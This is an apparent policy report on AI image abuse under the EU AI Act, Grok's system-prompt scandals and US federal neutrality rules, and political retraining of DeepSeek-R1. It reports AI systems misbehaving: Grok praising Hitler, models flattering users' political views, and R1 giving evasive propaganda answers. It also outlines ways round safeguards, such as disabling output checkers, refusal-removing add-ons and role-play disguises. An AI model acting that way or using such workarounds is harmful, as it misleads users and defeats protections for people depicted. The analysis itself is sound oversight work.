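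Vergnolle gives evidence that the weakness was organisational as well as technical. Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents reported by The Washington Post. By the end of that year, Grok had 83.5 million monthly users, by one estimate. X has published three annual reports on the risks of its service, as EU law requires of the largest platforms, but none assesses Grok. One report rates the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok because it was either part of X's service or a related system.

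Several authorities opened investigations, mostly under laws about platforms and personal data:

- Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, began investigating X under the Online Safety Act on 12 January. In February, it explained that it could not investigate the creation of images in the stand-alone Grok service, because that Act does not cover every chatbot.
- California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of xAI on 14 January and sent the company a cease-and-desist letter two days later.
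- The European Commission opened formal proceedings against X on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Vergnolle describes the case as undecided on 3 December 2026.
- The British and Irish data protection regulators opened formal investigations too, as Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports.

The Commission's original proposal to amend the AI Act did not change the list of prohibited practices. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, political groups in the European Parliament and national governments pushed to extend it. EU lawmakers reached a political deal on 11 March 2026, which The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026) calls "direct fallout from the Grok scandal". *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026), a policy brief for the campaign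 group AlgorithmWatch, welcomed the ban but called for careful drafting so that it would not cover legitimate uses.

### Which images the bans cover

The legislators added two bans. Article 5(1)(ba) covers realistic images, videos or audio that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. Article 5(1)(bb) covers child sexual abuse material, as defined in an earlier EU directive, regardless of consent. National law may allow exceptions to the second ban, for instance for police work or for testing a system's safeguards.

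The ban on images of adults is narrower than the public argument about Grok might suggest. Recital 12, in the explanatory preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lists the intimate parts and excludes realistic, partially nude pictures that do not reveal them. The ban therefore does not cover a picture of a colleague in an ordinary bikini, made without their permission, unless it shows sexually explicit activity. It probably would not cover a large share of the millions of images in the two estimates either, though the exact share is unknown. On this point, X's announcement of 14 January went further than the AI Act now does.

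The ban also doesn't cover edits that neither expose more of the body nor change the nature of a sexual act, such as brightening an existing nude photo. Images with cartoonish bodies are excluded too, but images in which the face and body look real are covered even if the setting is absurd, such as the surface of the moon.

### The provider's test

Article 5(1a) sets different tests for providers and deployers. A provider breaks the law if the system's intended purpose is to make the prohibited material. If a provider advertises an app for undressing classmates, the advertising proves that purpose. An app for adult performers who want intimate images of themselves can be lawful, but recital 12 calls for a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown.

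A provider that never intended such images can still break the law. In that case, a regulator has to establish several things about the system:

- Making the material is a reasonably foreseeable outcome, given the system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functions.
- The outcome is reproducible.
- It does not require significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent the outcome and correct misuse.

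After January 2026, there will rarely be doubt that abuse of a general image editor is foreseeable. The list of features extends beyond the model's weights to user-facing functions, such as an edit button beside every stranger's photo. That button makes abuse more foreseeable than it would be with the same model in a program for architects. The reproducibility requirement protects a provider from liability for a freak result that nobody can obtain again. The pictures need not be identical, since image models vary their output. A regulator could submit a few dozen similar requests, as the Reuters reporters did, and count how many produce a prohibited image.

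Most disputes will probably be about safeguards. Recital 12 gives examples from every layer of a product, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, restricting use, detecting abuse and acting on complaints. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. That sounds more lenient than the phrase "reliably prevent" in Article 5(1a), which a recital can help courts interpret but can't override. The lenient reading is still the sensible one, because no current filter stops everything and requiring perfection would outlaw every capable image generator. The provider also has to keep responding to misuse, since a filter that was adequate at launch stops being adequate once users share a phrase that defeats it and the provider does nothing.

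If a company offered Grok's tool in the EU today as it stood at the start of January, it would probably fail this test for any nude images the tool readily produced. The Commission can't use the new bans to penalise xAI for images made that winter, because the bans did not yet apply. xAI's tool was on the market long before 2 December 2026. The Act defines "placing on the market" as the first time a company makes a system available, so a provider might argue that the bans don't cover anything it released before that date. Paul, Weiss treats 2 December as the date by which the practices had to stop. This is the better view, because the duty to correct observed misuse would make little sense if it ended once a product was on sale.

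### The deployer's test

A deployer breaks the law only by using a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material, regardless of how good the system's safeguards are. An advertising agency may use an image generator that lacks safeguards to make pictures of sofas, even if the provider is breaking the law by selling it. Under recital 12, accidentally generating a nude is not a breach either. An agency does break the law if it bypasses a system's strong safeguards to make a nude image of a rival's employee, though the provider may have done nothing wrong.

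It is less clear whether the ban covers private individuals, who made many of the Grok images. Alexandersson (2026) writes in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa* (Swedish for "The EU now regulates what AI may create") that it does. The Act's definitions suggest otherwise, because Article 5(1a) prohibits use only by deployers, and private users are not deployers. The Act therefore probably doesn't cover a teenager who uses AI to undress a classmate in a picture as a private joke, but it does cover a man who sells such pictures. Criminal law may apply to both, and recital 15 allows for prosecution under it. Musk's promise that users would face the consequences therefore depends mostly on national police and prosecutors, who would have to pursue people one at a time, whereas the provider's test lets an authority act against the tool itself.

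### One image model in three configurations

Suppose a developer trains an image model that can edit photographs and draw naked bodies, and offers it on its own website behind a filter. The developer does not advertise intimate images. Since undressing people in photographs is a foreseeable use of such a model, the developer's legal position depends on the filter. If the filter stops plain requests and well-known rewordings, and the developer blocks new workarounds as people report them, the developer has probably complied even though an occasional image gets through.

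An integrator then builds a photo app on the same hosted model and switches the filter off because it keeps rejecting customers' beach pictures. The integrator sells the app under its own name, so the integrator is the provider of a new system. The app will edit photos to make people look naked on request and has no safeguards, so selling it is illegal, even though the integrator only wanted fewer complaints. The integrator could have legally accepted beach pictures by installing its own, more precise filter.

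The developer's responsibility depends partly on who can turn off the filter. A customer who changes a setting that the developer built is hardly making a significant technical modification. If any customer can turn the filter off, the developer has arguably supplied a system that produces the material without adequate safeguards. The developer has a better defence if it unlocks the setting only for customers who show that they have another filter, and then checks for abuse. Because it hosts the model, it keeps what recital 12 calls "effective control". The legislators suggest that such a provider may need ways to follow up and report misuse.

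Different authorities may supervise the two companies. Under the 2026 amendments, the Commission's AI Office has exclusive power over most systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying general-purpose model. It would therefore supervise the developer's website if the image model counts as general-purpose. A national authority would normally supervise the integrator's app. The Commission also has exclusive power over AI built into a very large platform, which would include Grok on X, though its supervision is meant to start from the platform's own risk assessments.

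In the last configuration, the developer publishes the model's weights, and a hobbyist downloads them and retrains the model on nude photographs. If the hobbyist offers the result online as an undressing service, the intended purpose decides the case, and the hobbyist is a provider. Alexandersson reaches the same conclusion about anyone who adapts an open-weight model such as Stable Diffusion or Flux for this purpose.

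The exclusion for private users applies only to deployers, and supplying a system for one's own use can make someone a provider. Read literally, the Act might therefore apply to a hobbyist who retrains a model and keeps it at home, but not to someone who privately uses another person's undressing app. The legislators are unlikely to have wanted this, and an authority would have little reason to test this reading when the criminal law is available.

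### What "significant technical modification" means for open weights

The developer of the original weights would answer that retraining is a significant technical modification, so it is not responsible for the hobbyist's images. That argument is convincing if the hobbyist had to teach the model a new ability, but less so if the model had already learned to draw naked bodies from its original training data and the hobbyist only removed its refusals.

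The Act does not define the phrase. Its definition of "substantial modification" applies to high-risk systems, where a new purpose or a rewritten prompt may be enough. The word "technical" suggests that a prompt alone is not enough here. Recital 12 supports this reading, since under it providers should allow for foreseeable circumvention that needs no significant technical modification, which must at least include clever wording.

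Many changes to a model fall between a clever prompt and full retraining. An open-weight image model may come with a separate program that checks each finished picture, and the user can disable it by deleting a line of code. The user can also load an add-on, a small file of extra weights that someone else has trained to produce nudes. A novice following instructions could make either change in minutes, so neither is significant if the test is the user's effort. Only the add-on is a modification if the test is the effect on the model's calculations.

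Neither the user's effort nor changes to the weights works well as the only measure. Counting only effort would make a developer responsible for its model whenever a stranger published a convenient add-on for it. Counting only changes to the weights would treat two developers the same even if one had removed nude photographs from its training data and the other had relied on training the model to refuse. It would be better to judge a published model by what it can do once someone removes the parts that are easy to remove. A checker that can be disabled by deleting one line would then count for little as a safeguard. Whoever wrote an add-on that supplies a missing ability would be responsible for that ability, and a developer that left the ability in its model would bear more responsibility than one that had removed it.

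An open-weight developer has fewer safeguards available, mainly cleaning its data and training its model to refuse. Recital 12 allows for this by requiring only corrective measures that are reasonable for the system's "release and distribution strategy (such as open-source releases)". After reports of abuse, the developer might publish a safer version and stop distributing the old one.

The developer may also argue that the ban does not apply to it, because Article 5 prohibits AI systems and a file of weights is only a model. Alexandersson finds it uncertain whether distributing weights alone is covered. An open-source licence is no defence, since Article 2(12) withholds the Act's open-source exemption from systems that fall under Article 5, but that rule also refers to systems. A developer that publishes weights together with a program and a page where visitors can try the model has probably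 supplied a system. A developer that uploads only the weights has a stronger argument. So does the author of an add-on, even one made for undressing people in images, though it would be perverse if that author escaped the ban by leaving out the user interface.

The European Commission may settle some of this. On the day the bans took effect, it published draft guidelines on them and invited comments until 8 January 2027 (*EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*). Like the 2025 guidelines, they will not bind a court.

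Authorities will have a practical reason to focus on open-weight developers, who are often easier to find than the people who run undressing services. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes and similar material. They found manipulated images of eight members, all women, still online, and pages for 22 members that linked directly to AI tools for making such images. They report that most of the harm is on small, often offshore sites. They want the ban to cover misuse of open-weight models, and they also want app stores, payment companies and web hosts to have duties. The Commission has begun with intermediaries it can reach. On 2 December, it asked Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep undressing apps from spreading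 through their services.

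## Political instructions in the system prompt: Grok and US federal purchasing rules

Grok's text answers on X caused two scandals in 2025, and xAI blamed both on the instructions given to the model. Two weeks after the second, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only politically neutral language models. To enforce that order, an agency may have to find out whether a slant comes from a model's weights or its configuration, which is difficult to do from outside.

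### What xAI changed in May and July 2025

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone edited the system prompt of the Grok account that replies to posts on X. For a few hours, the account kept bringing up the conspiracy theory of "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated subjects. One baseball podcast had asked about a player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025).

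xAI said in a statement quoted by IT-Online that the edit was unauthorised and had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI did not name the person responsible. It promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that whoever made the edit had got around an existing review process. Grok also questioned the Holocaust death toll that month, and The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not made clear whether the same edit was the cause.

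Something similar had happened in February, when X users noticed an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reports that xAI's Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had not asked for approval. xAI removed the line after users objected, and Babuschkin took this as a sign that keeping the prompts visible worked.

On 4 July, Musk announced that Grok had improved "significantly". Over the following days, xAI changed Grok's prompt, including by adding a line that, as Fortune reported, instructed it to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, a separate code update began adding an old set of instructions to the model's input. The next day, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". It also recommended camps when a user asked how Hitler would respond to supposed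 hatred of white people.

The old instructions were active for 16 hours before xAI took the account's replies offline. In its apology, quoted in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI called the cause "independent of the underlying language model". Its engineers had removed and varied instructions to find which ones produced the behaviour. They identified three, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduces: Grok was not afraid to offend politically correct people, it should reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and it should reply like a human and keep the post engaging. xAI concluded that these lines made Grok follow earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, instead of refusing.

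### Whether it matters that the weights were not at fault

xAI's experiments support a narrower claim than the one in its apology. They indicate that Grok would not have written those posts without the added lines, but not that the weights contributed nothing. None of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler. Another model with the same instructions might have made rude jokes, because what a model does when told to be offensive depends on its training.

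Musk and xAI gave other explanations too. On 9 July, xAI promised to update the model "where training could be improved", according to CBS News. Musk first called Grok "too compliant to user prompts" and later blamed "a system prompt regression", PC Gamer reports. On 12 July, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix the problem by changing the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming in "at the foundation model level" (Maginative reproduces the post). These accounts are compatible if the prompt triggered a tendency already in the weights, but in that case the cause was not independent of the model.

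For anyone harmed by the posts, it hardly matters whether the fault lay in the model or the prompt. xAI trained the model, wrote the prompt and ran the account, so it is responsible either way. Calling a prompt edit "unauthorised" does not help xAI much either. Employers often have to answer for what their staff do at work, and a company that lets one person rewrite a public chatbot's politics has a problem with its controls. By July, xAI had already had two unapproved edits and promised a review process. In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), US lawmakers asked which checks it had introduced after May.

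The distinction matters to firms that build their own products on Grok, because those products would not receive the X account's prompt but would inherit any tendency in the weights.

xAI released Grok 4 the day after the Hitler posts. When users asked the model for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said and aligned its answer with that. Willison reported that xAI responded by adding a line to the system prompt requiring independent analysis. An integrator that wrote its own prompt would have to know about the problem and add a similar line.

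### Measuring the effect of a hidden instruction

A short instruction can change a model's political descriptions even when the person who wrote the instruction has no political aim. Neumann and colleagues tested a larger and a smaller 2024 model from each of three companies: GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash-8B. They gave the user one of 50 identities, such as socialist, nationalist or Christian. The system prompt stated the identity in one condition, and the user's message stated it in another ("I am a socialist"). Two other conditions only hinted at it through the user's tastes and habits, and a control condition left it out.

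The models then wrote 200 words about each of the 50 groups, and a classifier scored how negative each description was. For each group, the researchers measured the gap between the most and least negative descriptions across audiences, then averaged these gaps. When the prompts stated the identity outright, the average gap was larger with the identity in the system prompt for five of the six models. The difference ranged from 0.062 for Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B to 0.335 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on a scale from 0 to 1. For GPT-4o mini, it was almost zero.

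For example, with a socialist named in the system prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet described centrists as people who maintain a status quo that exploits workers, while with a nationalist named there, it described them as people who lack the courage to stand up for the nation's values. When the socialist and the nationalist introduced themselves in the user's message instead, the model gave both much the same neutral paragraph about people who draw ideas from left and right.

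The researchers also had the models rank four cases by priority in each of 40 scenarios, such as choosing who should receive an organ transplant. For every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku, naming the audience in the system prompt moved the rankings further from the control than naming it in the user's message did.

The system prompt and the user's message differed in wording as well as position, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of position. Only the system prompt told the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", and that instruction could explain much of the difference. The result is still relevant to responsibility, because an integrator could innocently write the same sentence to make a product friendlier and end up with one that insults centrists.

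Newer systems also vary their political answers by user, even when no integrator has told them to. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) reports on 7,500 conversations with systems from six developers. Scripted users revealed a randomly assigned political identity through small talk, asked a political question and pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, GPT adapted its position to every kind of user, and Google's Gemma refused to take a position with anyone. Claude took a position with strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost never with other users. Grok moved towards conservative users' views but gave liberal users centrist answers.

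All six systems tailored their answers to the user when asked whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so inability does not explain why they adapted less on politics. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six gave every user the same position.

Timoneda also compared Grok 3 with Grok 4.3. On abortion, Grok 4.3 still accommodated conservative users but no longer accommodated liberal ones, while its average position stayed about the same. A buyer that tested only the average would have missed the change. A chatbot's behavior can also vary by language. Urman and Makhortykh, whose work Timoneda cites, found that Google's chatbot refused to answer 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin asked in Russian and 19% of those asked in English.

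### What an outsider can prove

Timoneda measured these differences but could not say which layer caused them, because developers disclose only part of what shapes an answer. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) gives a formal version of this problem. A language model scores each possible next word w, and the scores are converted into probabilities P(w). An operator who wants different probabilities, Q(w), can add log(Q(w)/P(w)) to each word's score before the system picks a word. This multiplies P(w) by Q(w)/P(w), which gives exactly Q(w). The method works for any Q that gives zero probability to every word that has zero probability under P.

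For example, suppose a model is equally likely to call a regulation a "safeguard" or a "burden". An operator can get an 80–20 split in favor of "safeguard" by adding about 0.47 to the score for that word and subtracting about 0.92 from the score for "burden". A second company could train a model that produces the same split with no adjustment. Someone who sees only the answers cannot tell the two systems apart, however many questions they ask.

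The proof covers only adjustments to word scores. Camargo extends the conclusion to hidden prompts, retrieved documents and fine-tuning by analogy, which is reasonable but not proved. An operator would also struggle to match another model exactly in every conversation, so real steering would be cruder and might leave irregularities. Even so, the two systems only need to be similar enough that an outsider can't distinguish them with the tests they are able to run.

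Outsiders sometimes have evidence beyond the model's answers. If the weights are public, they can run the model without the operator's additions and compare the results. A hidden prompt may leak, and retrieved documents may show up in an answer, though score adjustments leave no text. A slant that appears overnight and vanishes 16 hours later probably comes from the configuration, since retraining usually takes longer. Timing isn't conclusive, though, because an operator can also swap one weights file for another in minutes.

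### Published prompts and logs

Readers can find a bad instruction in a published prompt, as they did in February 2025, but they can't be sure that the published text is the text in use. By July, xAI had been publishing Grok's prompts for about two months, but Willison found in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the published history didn't include the line about offending politically correct people. xAI was uploading the prompts by hand, and Willison recommended publishing each one automatically when it goes live. This would help only if the published text also included any instructions added by other code, since other code added instructions in July.

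Asking the chatbot for its instructions is even less reliable. Neumann and colleagues quote a prompt that Microsoft's Azure service suggests to customers, which tells the model to decline requests for its rules because they are confidential. When a user reported that Grok 4 Heavy would not show its prompt, Willison could not tell whether xAI had blocked the request or the interface had failed to display the answer.

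An investigator could learn much more from a good log, which would record the complete text the model received for each answer, the version of the weights, the decoding settings and any later filtering. The investigator could then rerun the request with one instruction removed, as xAI's engineers did. They could also check whether an edit was really unauthorised by comparing the log with a record of who approved each change. They still couldn't tell from the log why the weights responded to an instruction as they did, and they would have to trust that the operator had kept it honestly.

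Camargo discusses attestation as a way to reduce that need for trust. Secure hardware signs a statement identifying the software it is running. The signature can confirm that a particular prompt and model were in use, but someone still has to judge whether the prompt was acceptable.

### The federal neutrality rule

The operator holds the prompts and the logs, so it makes sense to make the operator responsible for disclosure. The US government has done this through its purchasing power. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which Trump signed on 23 July 2025, lets agencies buy only language models developed under two principles. Models must be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and they must be neutral and nonpartisan. Developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless these are "prompted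 by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

That exception makes disclosure at least a partial defence. Under the order, the government's budget office must let vendors meet the transparency requirement by disclosing a system prompt, specifications or evaluations, and must avoid requiring them to disclose model weights where practicable. A vendor could therefore argue that a slanted instruction is allowed if users can easily read it, although the same principle requires models to be neutral tools.

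The word "intentionally" leaves a larger gap. If xAI's account of July 2025 is right, nobody meant to activate the old instructions, so the ban on built-in judgments would not cover them. The May edit was intentional, but the order does not specify whether the intent of an employee acting without approval counts as the developer's.

The budget office followed with memorandum M-26-04, Vought's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Agencies must ask every vendor for four things:

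- the acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarises training, risks and test results
- guides for users
- a way for users to report biased answers

System prompts belong to an optional "enhanced" tier rather than this list. An agency may use that tier if its plans for the model call for more information. It can then also ask about content filters, bias tests and changes made to comply with foreign rules, such as China's. If the vendor did not develop the model, the agency can ask what prompts, filters or fine-tuning the vendor added. An agency that asks only for the minimum could therefore buy a model without seeing its system prompt.

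Agencies should make the relevant requirements material to eligibility and payment, so they can terminate a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memorandum does not bind agencies when they buy national security systems, and it expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

### When the agency writes the prompt

An agency can also cause a slant, for example if a benefits office buys a neutral assistant and instructs it to describe the administration's policies favourably. The memorandum applies to any language model an agency buys, regardless of how the agency later modifies or uses it. It also lists customisable system instructions among the controls that an agency may ask a vendor about. But it does not require the agency to disclose its own instructions to the public, and it does not state who is responsible if those instructions make a neutral model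 partisan.

Whether the order's exception applies depends on who counts as the "end user". It would apply if the end user is the agency, which prompted the judgment and can read it. It would not apply if the end user is a citizen on the agency's website, because the instruction is hidden from the person it is meant to influence. The second reading fits the rule's purpose better, but the prohibition is addressed to developers, and the benefits office did not develop the model.

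The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, proposed more specific contract terms in March 2026. Its draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would give the government ownership of the system prompts it submitted and any configuration built specifically for it. The government could test the system "as deployed and configured for government users" with its own benchmarks, which it would not have to disclose. If the agency terminated the contract because the vendor broke the neutrality terms, the vendor would pay reasonable decommissioning costs.

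Under these terms, the vendor could be no better able than an outsider to find the cause of a failure. If the benefits office's assistant failed a secret test, the vendor might suspect the agency's instruction but be unable to rerun the test with that instruction removed. Its best defence would be that it had promised only "commercial efforts" to ensure neutrality. The draft also left out the exception for judgments that users can readily see, so publishing a slanted prompt would no longer be a clear defence.

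The prime contractor would also be responsible for the company that supplies its model. This gives the government one party to pursue, but a reseller may have no access to the developer's instructions. The memorandum acknowledges that vendors further from the developer generally have less information.

Another term required contractors who identified a service change that materially increased bias to report it within seven days. Grok's two episodes lasted a few hours and 16 hours, so under this rule an agency might not have learned about either one until it was over. Frequent automated testing would be more likely to catch such a change while it was in effect.

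GSA published a revised draft in June that gave vendors written notice and time to fix a problem before termination, capped their liability for decommissioning and protected their trade secrets (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) explain in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the draft's duties extended down the supply chain, even to developers and integrators with no government contract. The contractors' association PSC (2026) called this unworkable for developers of open-weight models. These developers may not know who is using their models, a problem that also arises with the AI Act's written agreements.

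Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected in August, and the neutrality principles were among the disputed points (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). GSA issued the clause at the start of October, before formal rulemaking. It took effect on 19 October with some of the changes that industry groups had requested (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*).

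### Arguments over the federal rule

The order's main justification is that the government should be slow to regulate private AI products but has a duty not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. This distinction is sensible because a purchasing rule leaves companies free to sell slanted models to everyone else. Disclosure also lets vendors choose their own methods. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told a Senate subcommittee that the consequences of selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh".

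The order's idea of neutrality is open to dispute, however, because the only ideology it names as a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion. The budget office dropped that example when it restated the principle, but GSA put it back in the March draft. A vendor could reasonably worry that officials would look harder for one kind of slant than for others.

Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, calls the memorandum a good starting point but criticises its enforcement. Vendors can choose how much detail to put in their model cards, and they test their own products. Users' complaints go to the vendor, which has an interest in playing them down. Hickok wants independent evaluations and public reporting. The government-run tests in the March draft would address part of this criticism, but the public would not be able to see the results.

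Grok is Hickok's main example. A coalition that included Hickok's organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, warned the budget office that buying Grok violated the executive order, citing the "white genocide" and Holocaust answers among others. The government nevertheless kept expanding its use of Grok. xAI had signed an 18-month federal contract in September 2025, three months before the memorandum, at 42 cents per agency. Agencies have to add the neutrality terms to existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before using an option to extend them. Grok's contract could therefore run on its original terms until about March 2027 unless it is amended earlier.

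## Retraining DeepSeek-R1 in opposite political directions

xAI could end Grok's July episode by removing a few lines of text. A political slant in the weights usually takes further training to remove, and when a developer has published the weights, anyone with enough computing power can do that training. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It used the MIT licence, which lets anyone change and redistribute them.

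By September, Perplexity and Microsoft had each retrained R1 to answer questions about Chinese politics that it used to evade, while Huawei and Zhejiang University had retrained it to refuse more. Chinese law makes whoever offers a chatbot to the public responsible for controlling its political content. The EU's AI Act can make the organisation that changes a model responsible for the change, but the European Commission's main test for this is how much computation the change used, and reversing a model's politics takes very little.

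### What the weights do and what DeepSeek's service adds

R1's censorship comes partly from its weights and partly from filters on DeepSeek's servers. According to Lin, the filters in the official app can interrupt or overwrite answers about the 1989 Tiananmen protests or Taiwan's political status.

DeepSeek describes a filter of this kind in its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). After each round of conversation, software compares the user's question with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the question, R1's answer and 11 written standards to another DeepSeek model, V3. The service uses V3's review to decide whether to retract the answer. One standard requires answers to comply with "relevant local policies, laws, and regulations". The others cover matters such as insults, illegal activity and investment advice.

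This filter is configuration, so companies that run R1 on their own servers don't get it. DeepSeek recommends that they build a similar one and notes that they can write their own standards.

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, studied the censorship that remains when people run R1 themselves. They collected questions on subjects that are sensitive in China, removed any that three other models flagged as harmful, and kept the ones that R1 censored. The resulting 10,030 questions can't show how often R1 censors, because they were chosen for being censored. A fresh set of 2,880 questions, 30 on each of 96 sensitive subjects, gives a better measure. R1 censored every question on 66 of the subjects and more than 90% of the questions on 86 of them. Its lowest rate was two-thirds, on the Great Leap Forward.

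Few of these answers were open refusals. In 97.3% of the 10,030 cases, R1 skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China. When asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, it replied that Taiwan had been part of China since ancient times. Users may not realise that such an answer leaves something out, as they would with a refusal. When the researchers translated the questions, R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi.

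V3, which contributed to R1's training, censored only 13.4% of the same questions. The comparison exaggerates the difference because the researchers had picked questions that R1 would fail, but it still suggests that much of the censorship came from R1's later training. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified a pattern of activity inside an R1 model, labelled it Chinese government alignment, then strengthened and weakened it to measure the effect on answers to 30 neutrally worded questions.

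One result is hard to explain by the weights alone. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared R1's answers to 100 questions on sensitive Chinese subjects with those of a group of mostly Western models. R1's answers differed markedly from the others, but the answers from a copy of R1 hosted by Amazon did not. On 100 questions about US politics, the two copies were nearly indistinguishable. The host's settings, an added filter or a different version of the weights could each explain the difference on Chinese subjects. The name "DeepSeek-R1" therefore isn't enough to identify what a customer will get, and anyone investigating a complaint would also need to know who was hosting the model and how.

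DeepSeek's newer models still treat criticism of China differently. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test of whether models will help with political influence campaigns, DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests involving benign claims and 18% of those involving claims critical of China. An overall compliance rate would make these refusals look like general caution about propaganda. For ten of the 19 models tested, compliance dropped by less than 10 points between the two types of request.

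### Three retrained versions

Perplexity, an American AI search company, released its version, R1 1776, in February 2025. The company identified about 300 censored topics and assembled 40,000 prompts in several languages for the retraining. Perplexity's *R1 1776* model card describes tests on more than 1,000 examples, in which human annotators and other language models judged whether answers were evasive or sanitised. It also reports that the model's mathematics and reasoning stayed on par with R1's.

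R1 1776 gave no censored answers when Naseh and colleagues asked it their 10,030 questions. Perplexity's claim that the model's information is also "unbiased, accurate, and factual" is harder to support. The researchers had two OpenAI models compare R1 1776's answers with uncensored answers from the original R1. GPT-4.1 judged the original more accurate in 58% of cases, and o3 in 62.5%. According to GPT-4.1, one of R1 1776's answers wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests. Automated judges also make mistakes, but a model trained to answer every question about Chinese dissidents may still lack accurate information about them.

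Microsoft released MAI-DS-R1 in April 2025, aiming for a model that would answer blocked political questions and produce less harmful material. The *MAI-DS-R1* model card lists about 350,000 multilingual training examples on topics with reported biases, plus 110,000 public examples meant to teach safe behaviour. On 3,300 prompts in 11 languages about subjects that R1 had blocked, the new model answered 99.3%, the same as R1 1776, and scored higher for relevance. (The card uses the word "blocked" for the 99.3%, but the measure it describes is the share unblocked.) On 320 requests for harmful or infringing material, it did better than both R1 and R1 1776.

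Huawei announced DeepSeek-R1-Safe in September 2025. It developed the model with Zhejiang University, apparently without DeepSeek's involvement, according to Reuters' *Chinas Huawei co develops DeepSeek model improves censoring*. The developers' page, *DeepSeek-R1-Safe 框架* ("framework"), describes training examples in Chinese and English based on Chinese and foreign laws and on "core values", but doesn't give their number. Like the two American companies, the developers published the new weights.

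Huawei reported that the model was "nearly 100 percent successful" against common harmful content, a category that combines politically sensitive material with toxic speech and incitement to crime. The success rate fell to 40% when testers disguised their requests, for example through role play. Huawei reported an overall score of 83%, 8% to 15% better than the original R1 and a large Alibaba model.

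| | R1 1776 | MAI-DS-R1 | DeepSeek-R1-Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who retrained it | Perplexity | Microsoft | Huawei and Zhejiang University |
| Political aim | Answer more | Answer more | Refuse more |
| Training data | 40,000 prompts | About 460,000 examples | Not published |
| Main test | More than 1,000 examples | 3,300 blocked prompts and 320 harmful ones | Harmful and political requests, plain and disguised |
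| Main result | Censored none of Naseh and colleagues' 10,030 questions | Answered 99.3% of blocked prompts | Nearly 100% on plain requests, 40% on disguised ones |
| Effect on general ability | On par with R1 | On par with R1 | Less than 1% worse |

The results in the table aren't on the same scale, because Huawei counts a refusal on a political question as a success and the American companies count it as a failure. Huawei gives no separate figure for politics, so its success rate on political questions may be higher or lower than its total. The name DeepSeek-R1-Safe is also ambiguous, because a team from China Unicom, a telecoms company, had already used it for a different retrained model in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025).

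### China's rule for public services

As Reuters notes, Chinese regulators require AI models and the applications built on them to reflect "socialist values" before public release. The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other government bodies issued in July 2023 and which took effect that August.

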